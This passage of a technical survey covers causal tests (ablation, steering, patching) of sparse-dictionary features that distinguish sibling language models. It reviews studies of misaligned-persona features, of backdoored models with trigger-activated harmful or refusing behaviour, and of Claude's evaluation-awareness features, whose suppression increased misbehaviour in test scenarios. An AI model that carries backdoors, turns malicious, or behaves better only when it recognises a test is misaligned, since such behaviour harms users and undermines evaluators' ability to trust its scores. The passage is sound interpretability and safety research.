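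Some researchers instead set the feature to zero and replace the whole activation with the dictionary's new reconstruction. The baseline must then be the unedited reconstruction, because the dictionary's errors also affect the output. In the neutrino model, replacing the activation with its reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for replacing it with the average activation. Subtracting only the feature's contribution avoids this problem because it leaves the reconstruction error in the activation.

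Suppose A refuses 40 percent of the held-out requests without ablation, 12 percent with the feature ablated, and about 40 percent with comparable features ablated instead. This supports the claim that most of A's refusals on these prompts depend on the feature. On other prompts, A might refuse through a different mechanism.

If the refusal rate doesn't change, the feature may still affect a different output. One of Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' features fires on bright events with little noise, and it passed strict checks of what it responds to. Removing it raised the model's error in predicting direction by 0.034°, about as much as removing unrelated features that fire equally often (0.024°). But a second output network, trained to predict the size of that error, did depend on the feature. Similarly, A's refusal feature might affect how A explains a refusal but not whether it refuses.

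A null result can also mean that other features carry the same signal. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for features behind a model's assistant character and the roles it plays. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to. They note that feature splitting could explain this, and that the model can also recover the same information from other tokens.

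The remedy is to ablate features in groups. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten candidates already make 45 pairs and 120 triples. A researcher can instead ablate the top one, two, five and ten candidates in turn and plot the refusal rate alongside the rates for control groups of the same sizes. A steep early drop would suggest that a few features matter most, while a slow decline would suggest that many contribute.

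Removing a group of features can also have an effect because of one member that doesn't fit the group's label. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed whole families of features that respond to clean events, 194 of them in their main dictionary. In three of four dictionaries trained from different seeds, the predicted direction hardly changed. In the fourth, it moved by about 10° because the family included a feature that the whole reconstruction depended on and that did not qualify as a clean-event feature. Repeating a group ablation while leaving out one feature at a time would reveal such a case.

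### Zero or the mean

The formula above is zero-ablation, since it leaves the feature with an activation of zero. Mean-ablation replaces the activation with its average over some set of texts:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \big(f_k(\mathbf{h}) - \bar{f}_k\big)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Zero-ablation tests whether the output depends on the feature being present, while mean-ablation tests whether it depends on how the feature varies from text to text. For a feature that is silent on almost every token, the mean is close to zero, so the two tests give nearly the same result. For a feature that fires nearly everywhere, the results can be very different. If its activation always lies between 49 and 51 and averages 50, zero-ablation lowers it by about 50, which gives the later layers an input they never received in training, while mean-ablation changes it by at most 1.

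The neutrino model has a feature of this kind, whose average activation rises with an event's brightness. Setting it to zero raised the error in the predicted direction by 15.0° on bright events and 10.9° on dim ones. Moving it above its usual value also raised the error, which was smallest when the feature was left unchanged. The better interpretation is that the later layers work properly only when this feature stays near its usual value, so the errors from zeroing it are not strong evidence that the model uses brightness to find the direction.

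Mean-ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose A refuses whenever the refusal feature exceeds 4, and the feature lies between 5 and 7 on harmful requests and at 0 on harmless ones. The average over harmful requests is 6, so A still refuses them all when every value is replaced with this average, even though it cannot refuse without the feature. If half the texts used for the average are harmless, the average is 3 and the refusals stop. A report should give both results and say which texts the average comes from.

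### Steering in the sibling where it doesn't fire

Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature's decoder direction to B's activation at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_k}{\|\mathbf{d}_k\|}$$

The strength *c* should start at a value that occurs naturally in A. If the feature's average activation when it fires in A is 6 and its decoder direction has length 1, then *c* = 6 adds the direction to B at about the strength it ordinarily has in A. If B starts to refuse at this strength, adding the direction is enough to produce refusals in B on these prompts. If B refuses only at *c* = 60, we learn little about what happens in A.

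The effect may partly come from similar features. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the one being tested, steering by 6 also adds 3 along the other direction. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less steering strength to raise the refusal rate, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546 in one model. A positive result therefore shows an effect of the direction, and the researcher should steer with its closest neighbours separately before attributing the effect to the feature alone.

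A null result applies only to the strengths tested, so an accurate report would say, for example, "no effect up to a strength of 20." Khan and colleagues define a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, only 2 of 75 features did not reach that threshold within the range tested, but at layer 36, 46 of 100 did not. Steering may also fail in B because its later layers cannot turn the direction into a refusal without some other change that A's fine-tuning made.

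### Patching between the siblings

Steering adds the same amount to every token, whereas the feature in A is strong on some tokens and absent on others. Patching copies this pattern. The researcher runs the same text through both models with one dictionary and gives B the value that the feature has in A:

$$\mathbf{h}_B' = \mathbf{h}_B + \big(f_k^A - f_k^B\big)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the reverse patch, which lowers the feature in A to B's value. To patch during a response, the researcher runs both models on the text so far and takes the next token from the patched one. In a crosscoder the two models share the activation *f*ⱼ, so the patch to B adds *f*ⱼ times the difference between the two decoder directions.

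Patching is the most direct test of the asymmetry, because it changes only the gap between the siblings. If B refuses after the patch, the feature's extra activity in A is enough here to produce refusals in B. If A stops refusing after the reverse patch, A needs that extra activity here. A useful summary is the share of the gap in behaviour that the patch closes:

$$G = \frac{R_{B,\,\mathrm{patched}} - R_B}{R_A - R_B}$$

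With refusal rates of 40 percent in A, 1 percent in B and 14 percent in the patched B, *G* is 13/39, or a third.

If the patch has no effect, the researcher should copy A's entire activation at that layer into B. If B now refuses, the activation contains enough to make B refuse, and the feature is too small a part of it. If B still complies, the important difference is probably in the later layers, and no feature at this layer could have passed the test.

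Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used the same operation within a single model. They wrote feature values typical of clean events into noisy events, and vice versa, and the predicted direction stayed the same. Ablating the features had not changed it either, so this result strengthened their conclusion that the direction does not depend on those features.

Once the features, strengths and scoring are fixed, the researcher repeats the tests on the held-out prompts, because the size of an effect can change a lot between prompt sets. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a model denied having feelings or described itself as an AI in 87.5 percent of answers to questions about its identity, but in only 23 percent of answers to eight new introspective prompts. Steering in either direction lowered the rate on both sets. It also helps to repeat the tests with a second dictionary. If that dictionary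 splits the feature into several, the researcher ablates them together.

### Controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output, so each test needs controls that show the effect of an unrelated change. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if steering with it had a consistent effect, meaning the same change in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. They then steered with 50 random directions per layer, scaled to the strengths of real features. Of the three layers tested, 72 percent of random directions passed the same test at the earliest, 60 percent at the middle one and 40 percent at the latest. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence by itself. The kind of effect was more informative, since none of the random directions produced the assistant-like behaviour that some real features did.

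Khan and colleagues selected 300 features in Llama 3.1 8B that fired more on safety-related prompts, and every one raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points at some steering strength. Hundreds of features may affect refusal in that model, or almost any large change to its activations may cause refusal. Steering along random directions could help distinguish these explanations, but the controls they list don't include it.

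Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them don't resemble anything the later layers respond to. A stricter control uses other features from the same dictionary with similar firing rates and activations. In one test on GPT-2 Large, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that ablating the most active features had 1.52 times the effect of ablating other active features with matched activations. About two thirds of the effect would therefore have appeared with features chosen only for their activation strength. For patching, the control features should also have a similar gap between the siblings.

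An ordinary feature has a 1 in 51 chance of beating all 50 equally good controls, so testing more candidates requires more controls.

Adding and subtracting the feature at several strengths helps separate a meaningful effect from damage to the model. If the feature promotes refusals, adding it should raise the refusal rate and subtracting it should lower the rate, at least over some range. If both lower the rate, the researcher may just be disrupting the model.

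A specificity measure compares the change in the target behaviour with changes on unrelated tasks:

$$S_k = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{target}}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\Delta_j|}$$

Suppose ablation lowers the refusal rate by 28 points and changes the scores on four other tasks, such as recipes and arithmetic, by 1, 0, 2 and 1 points. The average change is 1, so *S* is 28. If the other scores had each changed by 25 points, *S* would be about 1.1 and the ablation would have damaged A generally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) applied a similar ratio to a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Among the seven features that matched one of 83 hand-written concepts, the median ablation specificity was only 1.63.

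The outputs also have to remain coherent, since a broken model that repeats "I cannot" would be counted as refusing. Khan and colleagues discard outputs that are shorter than five tokens, repeat one token more than 15 times in a row, or have a very low probability under the unsteered model. At one layer, this removed about 24 percent of the outputs. If that many are removed from a condition, its refusal rate describes only the remaining outputs, so the report should give the number removed.

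Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that such checks can fail. In some conditions, the usual rules for loops and length flagged no outputs even though vocabulary diversity had fallen to a third of normal. The model was recycling phrases instead of single words. Scoring outputs by their probability under the unsteered model favored the wrong ones, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. They therefore divide the number of distinct words by the total and compare this ratio with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts.

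### A label that holds at one strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue for testing a label with a grid of steering runs, rather than with one feature at one strength, as researchers often do. At each strength, the grid includes a run with the single feature, a run with a set of features steered together, and runs with random directions that distort the activation equally.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a feature they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked eight questions about the model's identity and sampled 12 answers to each at every steering strength. Unsteered activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a strength of 500 is roughly a third of that.

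| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged by the usual coherence rules |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying the feature reduced disclaimers, which would not be expected if it simply promoted them. At +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of that voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The change of voice is real, but on Qwen it mostly comes with damaged text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were free of recycled phrases and had a normal range of vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

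The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is better. Steering a similar feature by −200 lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 percent. The text remained as diverse as before, and 88.9 percent of the answers were intact. The label "AI self-disclaimer" describes when this feature fires, but steering it can produce another fluent voice that a reader would not predict from the label.

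Not every feature behaves like this. One that responds to humans creating art raised the use of philosophical words fairly steadily as its strength increased. With another, labeled "metaphysical questions", their use rose and then fell, but 88.9 percent of the answers at the highest strength were loops or nonsense. A search through all 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further change of voice, but the search rule missed the self-disclaimer feature, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

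### Three features that matter only together

The joint part of the grid used three Qwen features, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder about the cosmos. Their directions are nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. Steering any one of them by −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Steering all three by −500 together kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

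The researchers counted these codes in answers to six prompts and compared the result with other changes of about the same size:

| Change to the activation | Answers with placeholder codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 9.7% |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 1.1% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 | 0% |

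The 95 percent interval runs from 4.8 to 18.7 percent for the three features and from 0.11 to 0.54 percent for the random directions. The codes were concentrated in the recipes, where they appeared in 4 of 12 answers, compared with 2 of 400 for the random directions. So the size of the push alone doesn't explain the codes.

These figures count only one kind of damage. The detector looks for two patterns found in the joint outputs, which makes a difference easier to find. The random directions also reduced vocabulary diversity, to 0.65 of normal, compared with 0.56 for the three features. The five other feature sets caused loops or similar failures in 8.3 to 54.2 percent of answers, compared with 4.2 percent for the original three. Those three features damage the text in an unusual way, but not more than other features do.

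Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. Their method doesn't establish this, because it subtracts the same amount at every token, whether or not the features fire there. Features for philosophy and wonder may not fire anywhere in a tomato soup recipe, and subtracting them would then push the activation into a state that never normally occurs. Ablating all three on the recipe prompts would test whether the model normally relies on them.

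The results in other models are mixed. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3 percent of answers on practical tasks, while amplifying a single feature at the same strength broke none and random directions of the same total size broke 1.7 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8 percent of answers, and matched random directions broke none. But suppressing one feature at the same total size broke 12.5 percent and reduced the diversity of the text just as much, so the larger change may explain the joint effect in Llama.

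### Features that never fire but can be steered

Bal tested features on a toy model whose concepts are known in advance. The model compresses 32 input values into eight numbers and rebuilds them, and it represents 22 of the 32 concepts well. Bal trained two top-k dictionaries on those eight numbers, a good one with four active features per input and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each concept, Bal took the feature whose decoder direction matched it best, ignoring the sign, and tested that feature on inputs that contained only that concept.

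In the good dictionary, all 22 concepts had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these features never fired on their concept in 500 inputs, although their cosines were above 0.999. In the poor dictionary, 18 concepts had a match, and three of the matching features never fired on their concept. Bal's abstract reports a much higher share of silent features in the poor dictionary, 77 percent, but that figure comes from an earlier run that counted all 22 pairs. Only one of the 17 silent features in that run had a cosine of at least 0.90.

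All five silent matches occur because the toy model stores some pairs of concepts in opposite directions on one line. Suppose a model represented refusal as +3 and eager compliance as −3 along a single direction. A dictionary needs only one feature for this line, and its encoder passes only positive values. The feature fires on refusals but not on eager compliance, so ablating it can't affect the compliance.

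Steering with a negative strength does affect the silent concept. In the five cases, ablation had no effect on that concept, while steering with the correct sign moved it 143 to 310 times as much as the average other concept. Any report of a zero ablation result should therefore include how often the feature fired, because ablating a feature that never fired removes nothing.

In the sibling comparison, too, a feature that is silent in B may have a value before the threshold that is near zero or strongly negative. A strongly negative value on A's refusals would mean that the direction carries information in B, possibly about the opposite of refusing, even though the feature never fires there. The toy model is small and the five cases come from one training run, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in language models.

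### Wording the label

A label should claim no more than the tests support. For the refusal feature, take the version of the example in which it fires on 42 percent of A's responses when A reads them, and on 2 percent when B reads the same text. Stronger evidence permits stronger labels:

| Label | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "Fires on refusals, in A far more than in B" | The description predicts when the feature fires on new texts, and the gap on identical text exceeds the gaps between A and its retrained twins |
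| "Present in A's activations, not found in B's" | In addition, a search of B fails to find the direction, using latent scaling, several dictionaries trained on B, and values before the threshold |
| "Steering it produces refusals" | B refuses coherently at strengths that occur in A, and random directions and matched features don't have this effect |
| "A's refusals on these prompts depend on it" | Ablation lowers A's refusal rate on held-out prompts far more than the controls do, with little change on unrelated tasks |

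The two causal labels can apply even if B also has the feature. For example, the original GPT-4o already responded to the toxic persona feature. Successful steering is not enough to justify the last label. If steering works and ablation doesn't, the accurate label is "steering it produces refusals; removing it alone does not stop A's". If A stops refusing only when a group of features is ablated together, the last label applies to the group.

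A label is more useful when it includes numbers. In the example where ablation lowers the refusal rate from 40 to 12 percent, "70 percent of A's refusals on these prompts depend on it" is more informative than "A's refusals depend on it". The short name "refusal feature" is convenient in conversation, but in a report it suggests the strongest claim before anyone has tested that claim.

Bal recommends testing a feature for its intended use, because one that works for steering may be useless for monitoring, and repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the dictionary. Anyone who wants to judge or repeat the work needs the report to state:

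- the exact versions of both models, the layer, the dictionary and the texts used to train it;
- the behaviour, the scoring method and its error rate, and when the researchers fixed the threshold for an effect;
- how many candidates they tested, how they selected them, and which prompts they held out;
- the formula for each intervention, the tokens it changed, every strength and sign they tried, and the strengths at which the feature fires naturally;
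- the results for random directions and matched features, with the number of each;
- the changes on unrelated tasks, the coherence measure and the number of outputs they discarded;
- uncertainty intervals that treat prompts, rather than single answers, as the independent units;
- for every null, how often the feature fired, the largest strength they tested, and whether they ablated it alone or in a group.

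## What causal tests of model-specific features have found

Several teams have steered, blocked or ablated features that separate two sibling models. Most report that the features influence the behaviour being tested, but one study of a model trained further on mathematics detected no influence. The teams chose their features differently and used different controls, so even the positive results don't all justify the same label.

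### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. They used a GPT-4o grader to check the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. They steered the original GPT-4o at its middle layer with each of the 1,000 features that ranked highest by activation shift. For the features with the strongest effects, they then raised each feature's steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

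The ten features they kept were ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in the original list. The toxic persona feature, which had the strongest effect, ranked 10th. Steering with only the nine most shifted features would have missed all ten.

The features also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. When Wang and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on several kinds of misbehaviour, no model's pattern matched that of any single feature. The fine-tuned models therefore probably depend on several features at once, though the researchers say their understanding of the relationship is limited.

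In some models the toxic persona feature became more active without any measurable misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. They became misaligned when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature could give early warning of misalignment, because its activation rose before misalignment appeared as the share of bad data grew. The results also show that a feature with a known causal role can become more active without changing the measured behaviour.

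Steering the feature downwards reduced misalignment, but this is weaker evidence than ablation would be, because steering also changes tokens where the feature does not fire. The other 990 candidates are a rough control for upward steering, because they had also shifted but steering them upwards had weaker effects.

### The same search in open models

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at the last token before the response, then ranked features by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and this average difference. From the top 200 of 131,072 features, they picked ten per model by hand, based on the features' labels and how much steering changed the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice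 questions.

For Llama, the ten feature directions have cosines between 0.079 and 0.134 with the average difference. If the directions were at right angles to each other, they would together account for about 11 percent of the average difference's squared length. Yet when Arditi and Chen set the ten features to zero at a single layer, the misalignment rate fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent. They tested this on eight open-ended questions with 64 answers each. Some misalignment remained, so something outside this set also contributes.

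This test ablates the features in the model where they are more active, which Wang and colleagues' study did not do. However, the post does not report ablating ten other comparable features. In Llama, the ten features also became much more active in a copy trained on good data, which surprised Arditi and Chen. Much of the features' increase over the original model therefore cannot be specific to bad advice.

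Vetter and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring each activation shift against a benign fine-tune from the same domain. They took the 200 features with the largest rise in each domain and chose about 30 candidates per model, mostly by their labels. One in five produced misalignment when they steered the benign model with it, and all of these were in the middle layers.

The strongest feature was one in Gemma 3 27B for attempts to turn an assistant "uncensored" or evil. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. This larger effect shows that the feature can strongly influence the model's answers, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment comes from the feature.

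As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool of 200. The table gives the average over features of the highest misalignment rate each one reached while at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent:

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

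The random features had also shifted strongly, so a large shift alone hardly ever identified a cause of misalignment. Using labels to choose among the shifted features worked much better, even though labels had seemed to be poor guides to a feature's effect in several of the studies above. The researchers tried extra strengths for the promising features, which slightly biases the comparison in favour of the chosen ones, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

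Steering the harmful models in the opposite direction with one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1 percent. But the features that produced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across all the domains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind the model's misalignment. A feature can therefore produce misalignment when steered but still fail a test of whether a particular model's misalignment depends on it.

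They also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the causal features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text that activates a misalignment feature is therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, and the form of the examples also matters.

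### Blocking the features during training

*BLOCK-EM* tests what happens if fine-tuning cannot strengthen the suspected features. It selects these features in three stages. It first measures how activations shift between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice. An induce-and-repair test then keeps a feature only if steering with it makes the original model misaligned and steering against it repairs the fine-tuned one. Finally, it varies the steering strength for each remaining feature and ranks the features by their largest effect within a limit on incoherent answers.

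They then fine-tune the original model again with an added penalty:

$$L_{\mathrm{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{t,k}^{\theta} - z_{t,k}^{\mathrm{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{t,k}^{\mathrm{base}} - z_{t,k}^{\theta}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *z* is the activation of feature *k* at token *t* of the training answer, in either the model under training (θ) or a frozen copy of the original (base). *K*⁺ is the set of features whose activation rose in the misaligned model, and *K*⁻ is the set whose activation fell. If a feature in *K*⁺ has activation 2 in the original, raising it to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, and lowering it to 1 adds nothing. The total loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λ times this penalty.

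The training examples all teach bad advice on one subject, so success means the model still gives that bad advice but does not become malicious elsewhere. The researchers selected the features using financial advice, then blocked the same set in six domains and tested on prompts they had not used for selection. With a penalty weight of λ = 13,000, blocking reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14 percent relative to training without the penalty. The researchers also ran the pipeline on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B.

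The penalty experiment gives stronger evidence than steering about how fine-tuning normally produces misalignment, because it keeps the features near their original values instead of pushing them to unusual ones. It is also strong evidence that features found in one domain matter in others. The penalty can still affect more than the target features, because the weights that raise them also influence the rest of the model.

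With prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned despite the penalty. *BLOCK-EM* presents evidence that the model had shifted to other features or layers that serve a similar purpose. Fine-tuning therefore usually, but not always, produces misalignment through the blocked features.

### Backdoors that share features

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors use the same features. They ran identical triggered prompts through a clean Qwen3-8B and three backdoored versions. One version gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger, one refused to help without a password, and one wrote "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" when the prompt mentioned OpenAI. For each version, they took the ten features with the largest activation shift in either direction. Five features appeared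 in at least two of the three lists.

Such an overlap is very unlikely by chance, as each list holds only ten features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. The researchers then tested the five features on four backdoors that had played no part in the selection. They subtracted each direction on triggered prompts and recorded the reduction in the attack's success, then added it on clean prompts and recorded how often the behaviour appeared without a trigger:

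| Backdoor behaviour | Largest reduction when subtracted | Same feature when added to clean prompts | Highest rate from any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% (feature 25828) | 39% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81% (feature 25828) | 0% | 78% (feature 3459) |
| Misjudging sentiment, fine-tuned | 96% (feature 33881) | 76% | 91% (feature 40485) |
| Misjudging sentiment, edited weights | 42% (feature 33881) | 30% | 30% |

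Intervening on feature 25828 suppresses most of the harmful advice but never produces it, while intervening on feature 3459 produces it in 78 percent of cases but reduces it by only 14 percent. A single label such as "backdoor feature" would hide this difference. Producing the sentiment error is an easy test to pass. A direction trained to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour produced the error on every clean prompt but reduced the triggered error by less than 4 percent.

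The clean model in this comparison is the original, not a copy fine-tuned on similar data without a trigger, so some of the shared features may respond to fine-tuning in general. The weaker results for the backdoor made by editing the weights directly would fit this explanation, although Mahmoud and colleagues interpret them as partial overlap with the shared mechanism. Testing a benign fine-tune would help decide between the two explanations.

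Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, reach a less unified picture with a design that crosses two models with two kinds of input. Running clean and triggered inputs through both a clean and a poisoned model separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of the weights. Four features from Gemma 2 9B show the patterns they found, given here as mean activations:

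| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

On clean text, only the weight-modified feature differs much between the siblings. The mixed feature is strongly active in all four conditions, so a search for features that are inactive in the clean model would miss it even on triggered text.

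The most common type of feature depends on the attack. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the target label. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. Of the 60 features with the largest estimated contribution to each attack, 27 to 35 were interaction features in dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks, where mixed features were the largest group.

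Zeng and colleagues then clamped the suspicious features to reference values while the model ran. The triggers had worked on most or nearly all inputs, but clamping reduced their success rate to at most 10.8 percent in most dirty-label settings and at most 15.4 percent in most clean-label ones, with little loss on ordinary tasks. This supports a causal role for the features as a group.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they selected features differently. Mahmoud and colleagues kept only features that recurred across backdoors, which excluded any feature specific to one attack. Zeng and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the target label within each attack, so they could find attack-specific features.

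### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic has used the same approach on models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* examines how the model's internal representations changed during training, then reports what happened when researchers inhibited representations of evaluation awareness, the recognition that a scenario is a test. The siblings here are checkpoints from a single training process.

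Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the relevant features were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognition of test scenarios became more salient during training and influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. With the features suppressed, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

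The drop in remarks about testing fits the features' label. The rise in misbehaviour matters more for safety, because it suggests that ordinary test scores somewhat overstate how well the model behaves. It is also harder to interpret, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often the model misbehaves under equally strong steering with unrelated features.

A later Anthropic system card again includes a section on inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness, and Anthropic lists SAE features among the tools it used in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used gradient attribution to identify causally important features in a dictionary trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal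 representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had shown only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Adding chat features to a base model

Minder and colleagues tested features in bulk, without choosing a behaviour beforehand. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, changed it with features from the crosscoder, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. For a set of features *S*, the changed activation is

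$$\mathbf{h}_S(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big).$$

The paper prints this formula without the base direction, but its description of the result for all features holds only if that direction is subtracted. When *S* contains every feature, the sum replaces the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation, apart from constant terms. The only part of the base activation that remains is the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

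The researchers compared the hybrid's predictions for each next token with the chat model's own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the gap that a set of features closes is

$$1 - \frac{D_S}{D_\varnothing},$$

where $D_\varnothing$ is the divergence with the base activation left unchanged. They measured this on 512 conversations with responses from the chat model. The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they scored as over full responses. (They skipped the very first token of each response.)

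Using every feature closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over those nine tokens, and the figures were almost the same for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. To test the relative decoder norm, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features it ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them in half by rank. Over the nine tokens, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap and the lower half 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms closed no more of the gap than the other half, and sometimes less, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the more influential half.

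These results support using the BatchTopK norm to rank features by their importance to the chat model. They are weaker evidence about exclusive features, because the upper half contains 1,588 features and only 134 features in that crosscoder meet the usual cut-off for chat-only. More than nine tenths of the set that closed half the gap therefore had a base direction of noticeable length.

The crosscoder also misses much of the information that helps close the gap. In a further test, the researchers kept the base reconstruction and added the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. Over full responses, this error term closed slightly more of the gap than all the features together, but over the first nine tokens it did less than half as well. The features therefore capture the start of a response much better than the rest.

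Using the chat model's whole activation at the markers between turns and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as using the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. Much of the effect may therefore come from a few formatting tokens. The measure also covers the whole distribution of next words, so closing half of the gap doesn't mean reproducing half of the refusals or of any other behaviour.

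### A null result after training on mathematics

The clearest negative result comes from Fujisawa and Kondo's 2026 workshop paper, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which changed the model only through a low-rank adapter. They trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from the two models and selected features with a high score ν.

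High values of this ν mark features specific to the variant, whereas in Minder and colleagues' latent scaling, a ratio near 0 marks a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model. Applying their cut-offs to ν would therefore select the wrong features.

The high-ν (variant-specific) features recurred in crosscoders trained from different random seeds, even under a check that did not rely on shared words. Fujisawa and Kondo then ablated these features and compared the effect with that of a random change of matched magnitude. In 100 paired comparisons, the ablation did not detectably harm mathematical performance more than the random change did.

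Two further controls used the base model on both sides of the crosscoder. In one, both sides received the same activations, and none of the 12 crosscoders produced a high-ν feature. In the other, the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data, so paired activations came from different texts. These crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many high-ν features as the real comparison.

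The second control shows how a feature can look specific to one side when neither side has learned anything. If the left activation comes from text about cooking and the right from text about football, a cooking feature helps reconstruct only the left activation, so training favors giving it a direction on that side alone. These features were about as stable across seeds as those from the real comparison. Recurrence across seeds therefore rules out an accident of one training run but doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature.

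The real comparison found far fewer features and used properly paired activations, so the mismatch cannot fully explain them. Fujisawa and Kondo attribute these features to a general drift between the two models' activations, and conclude that a high ν and seed stability are not enough to establish a cause, even together.

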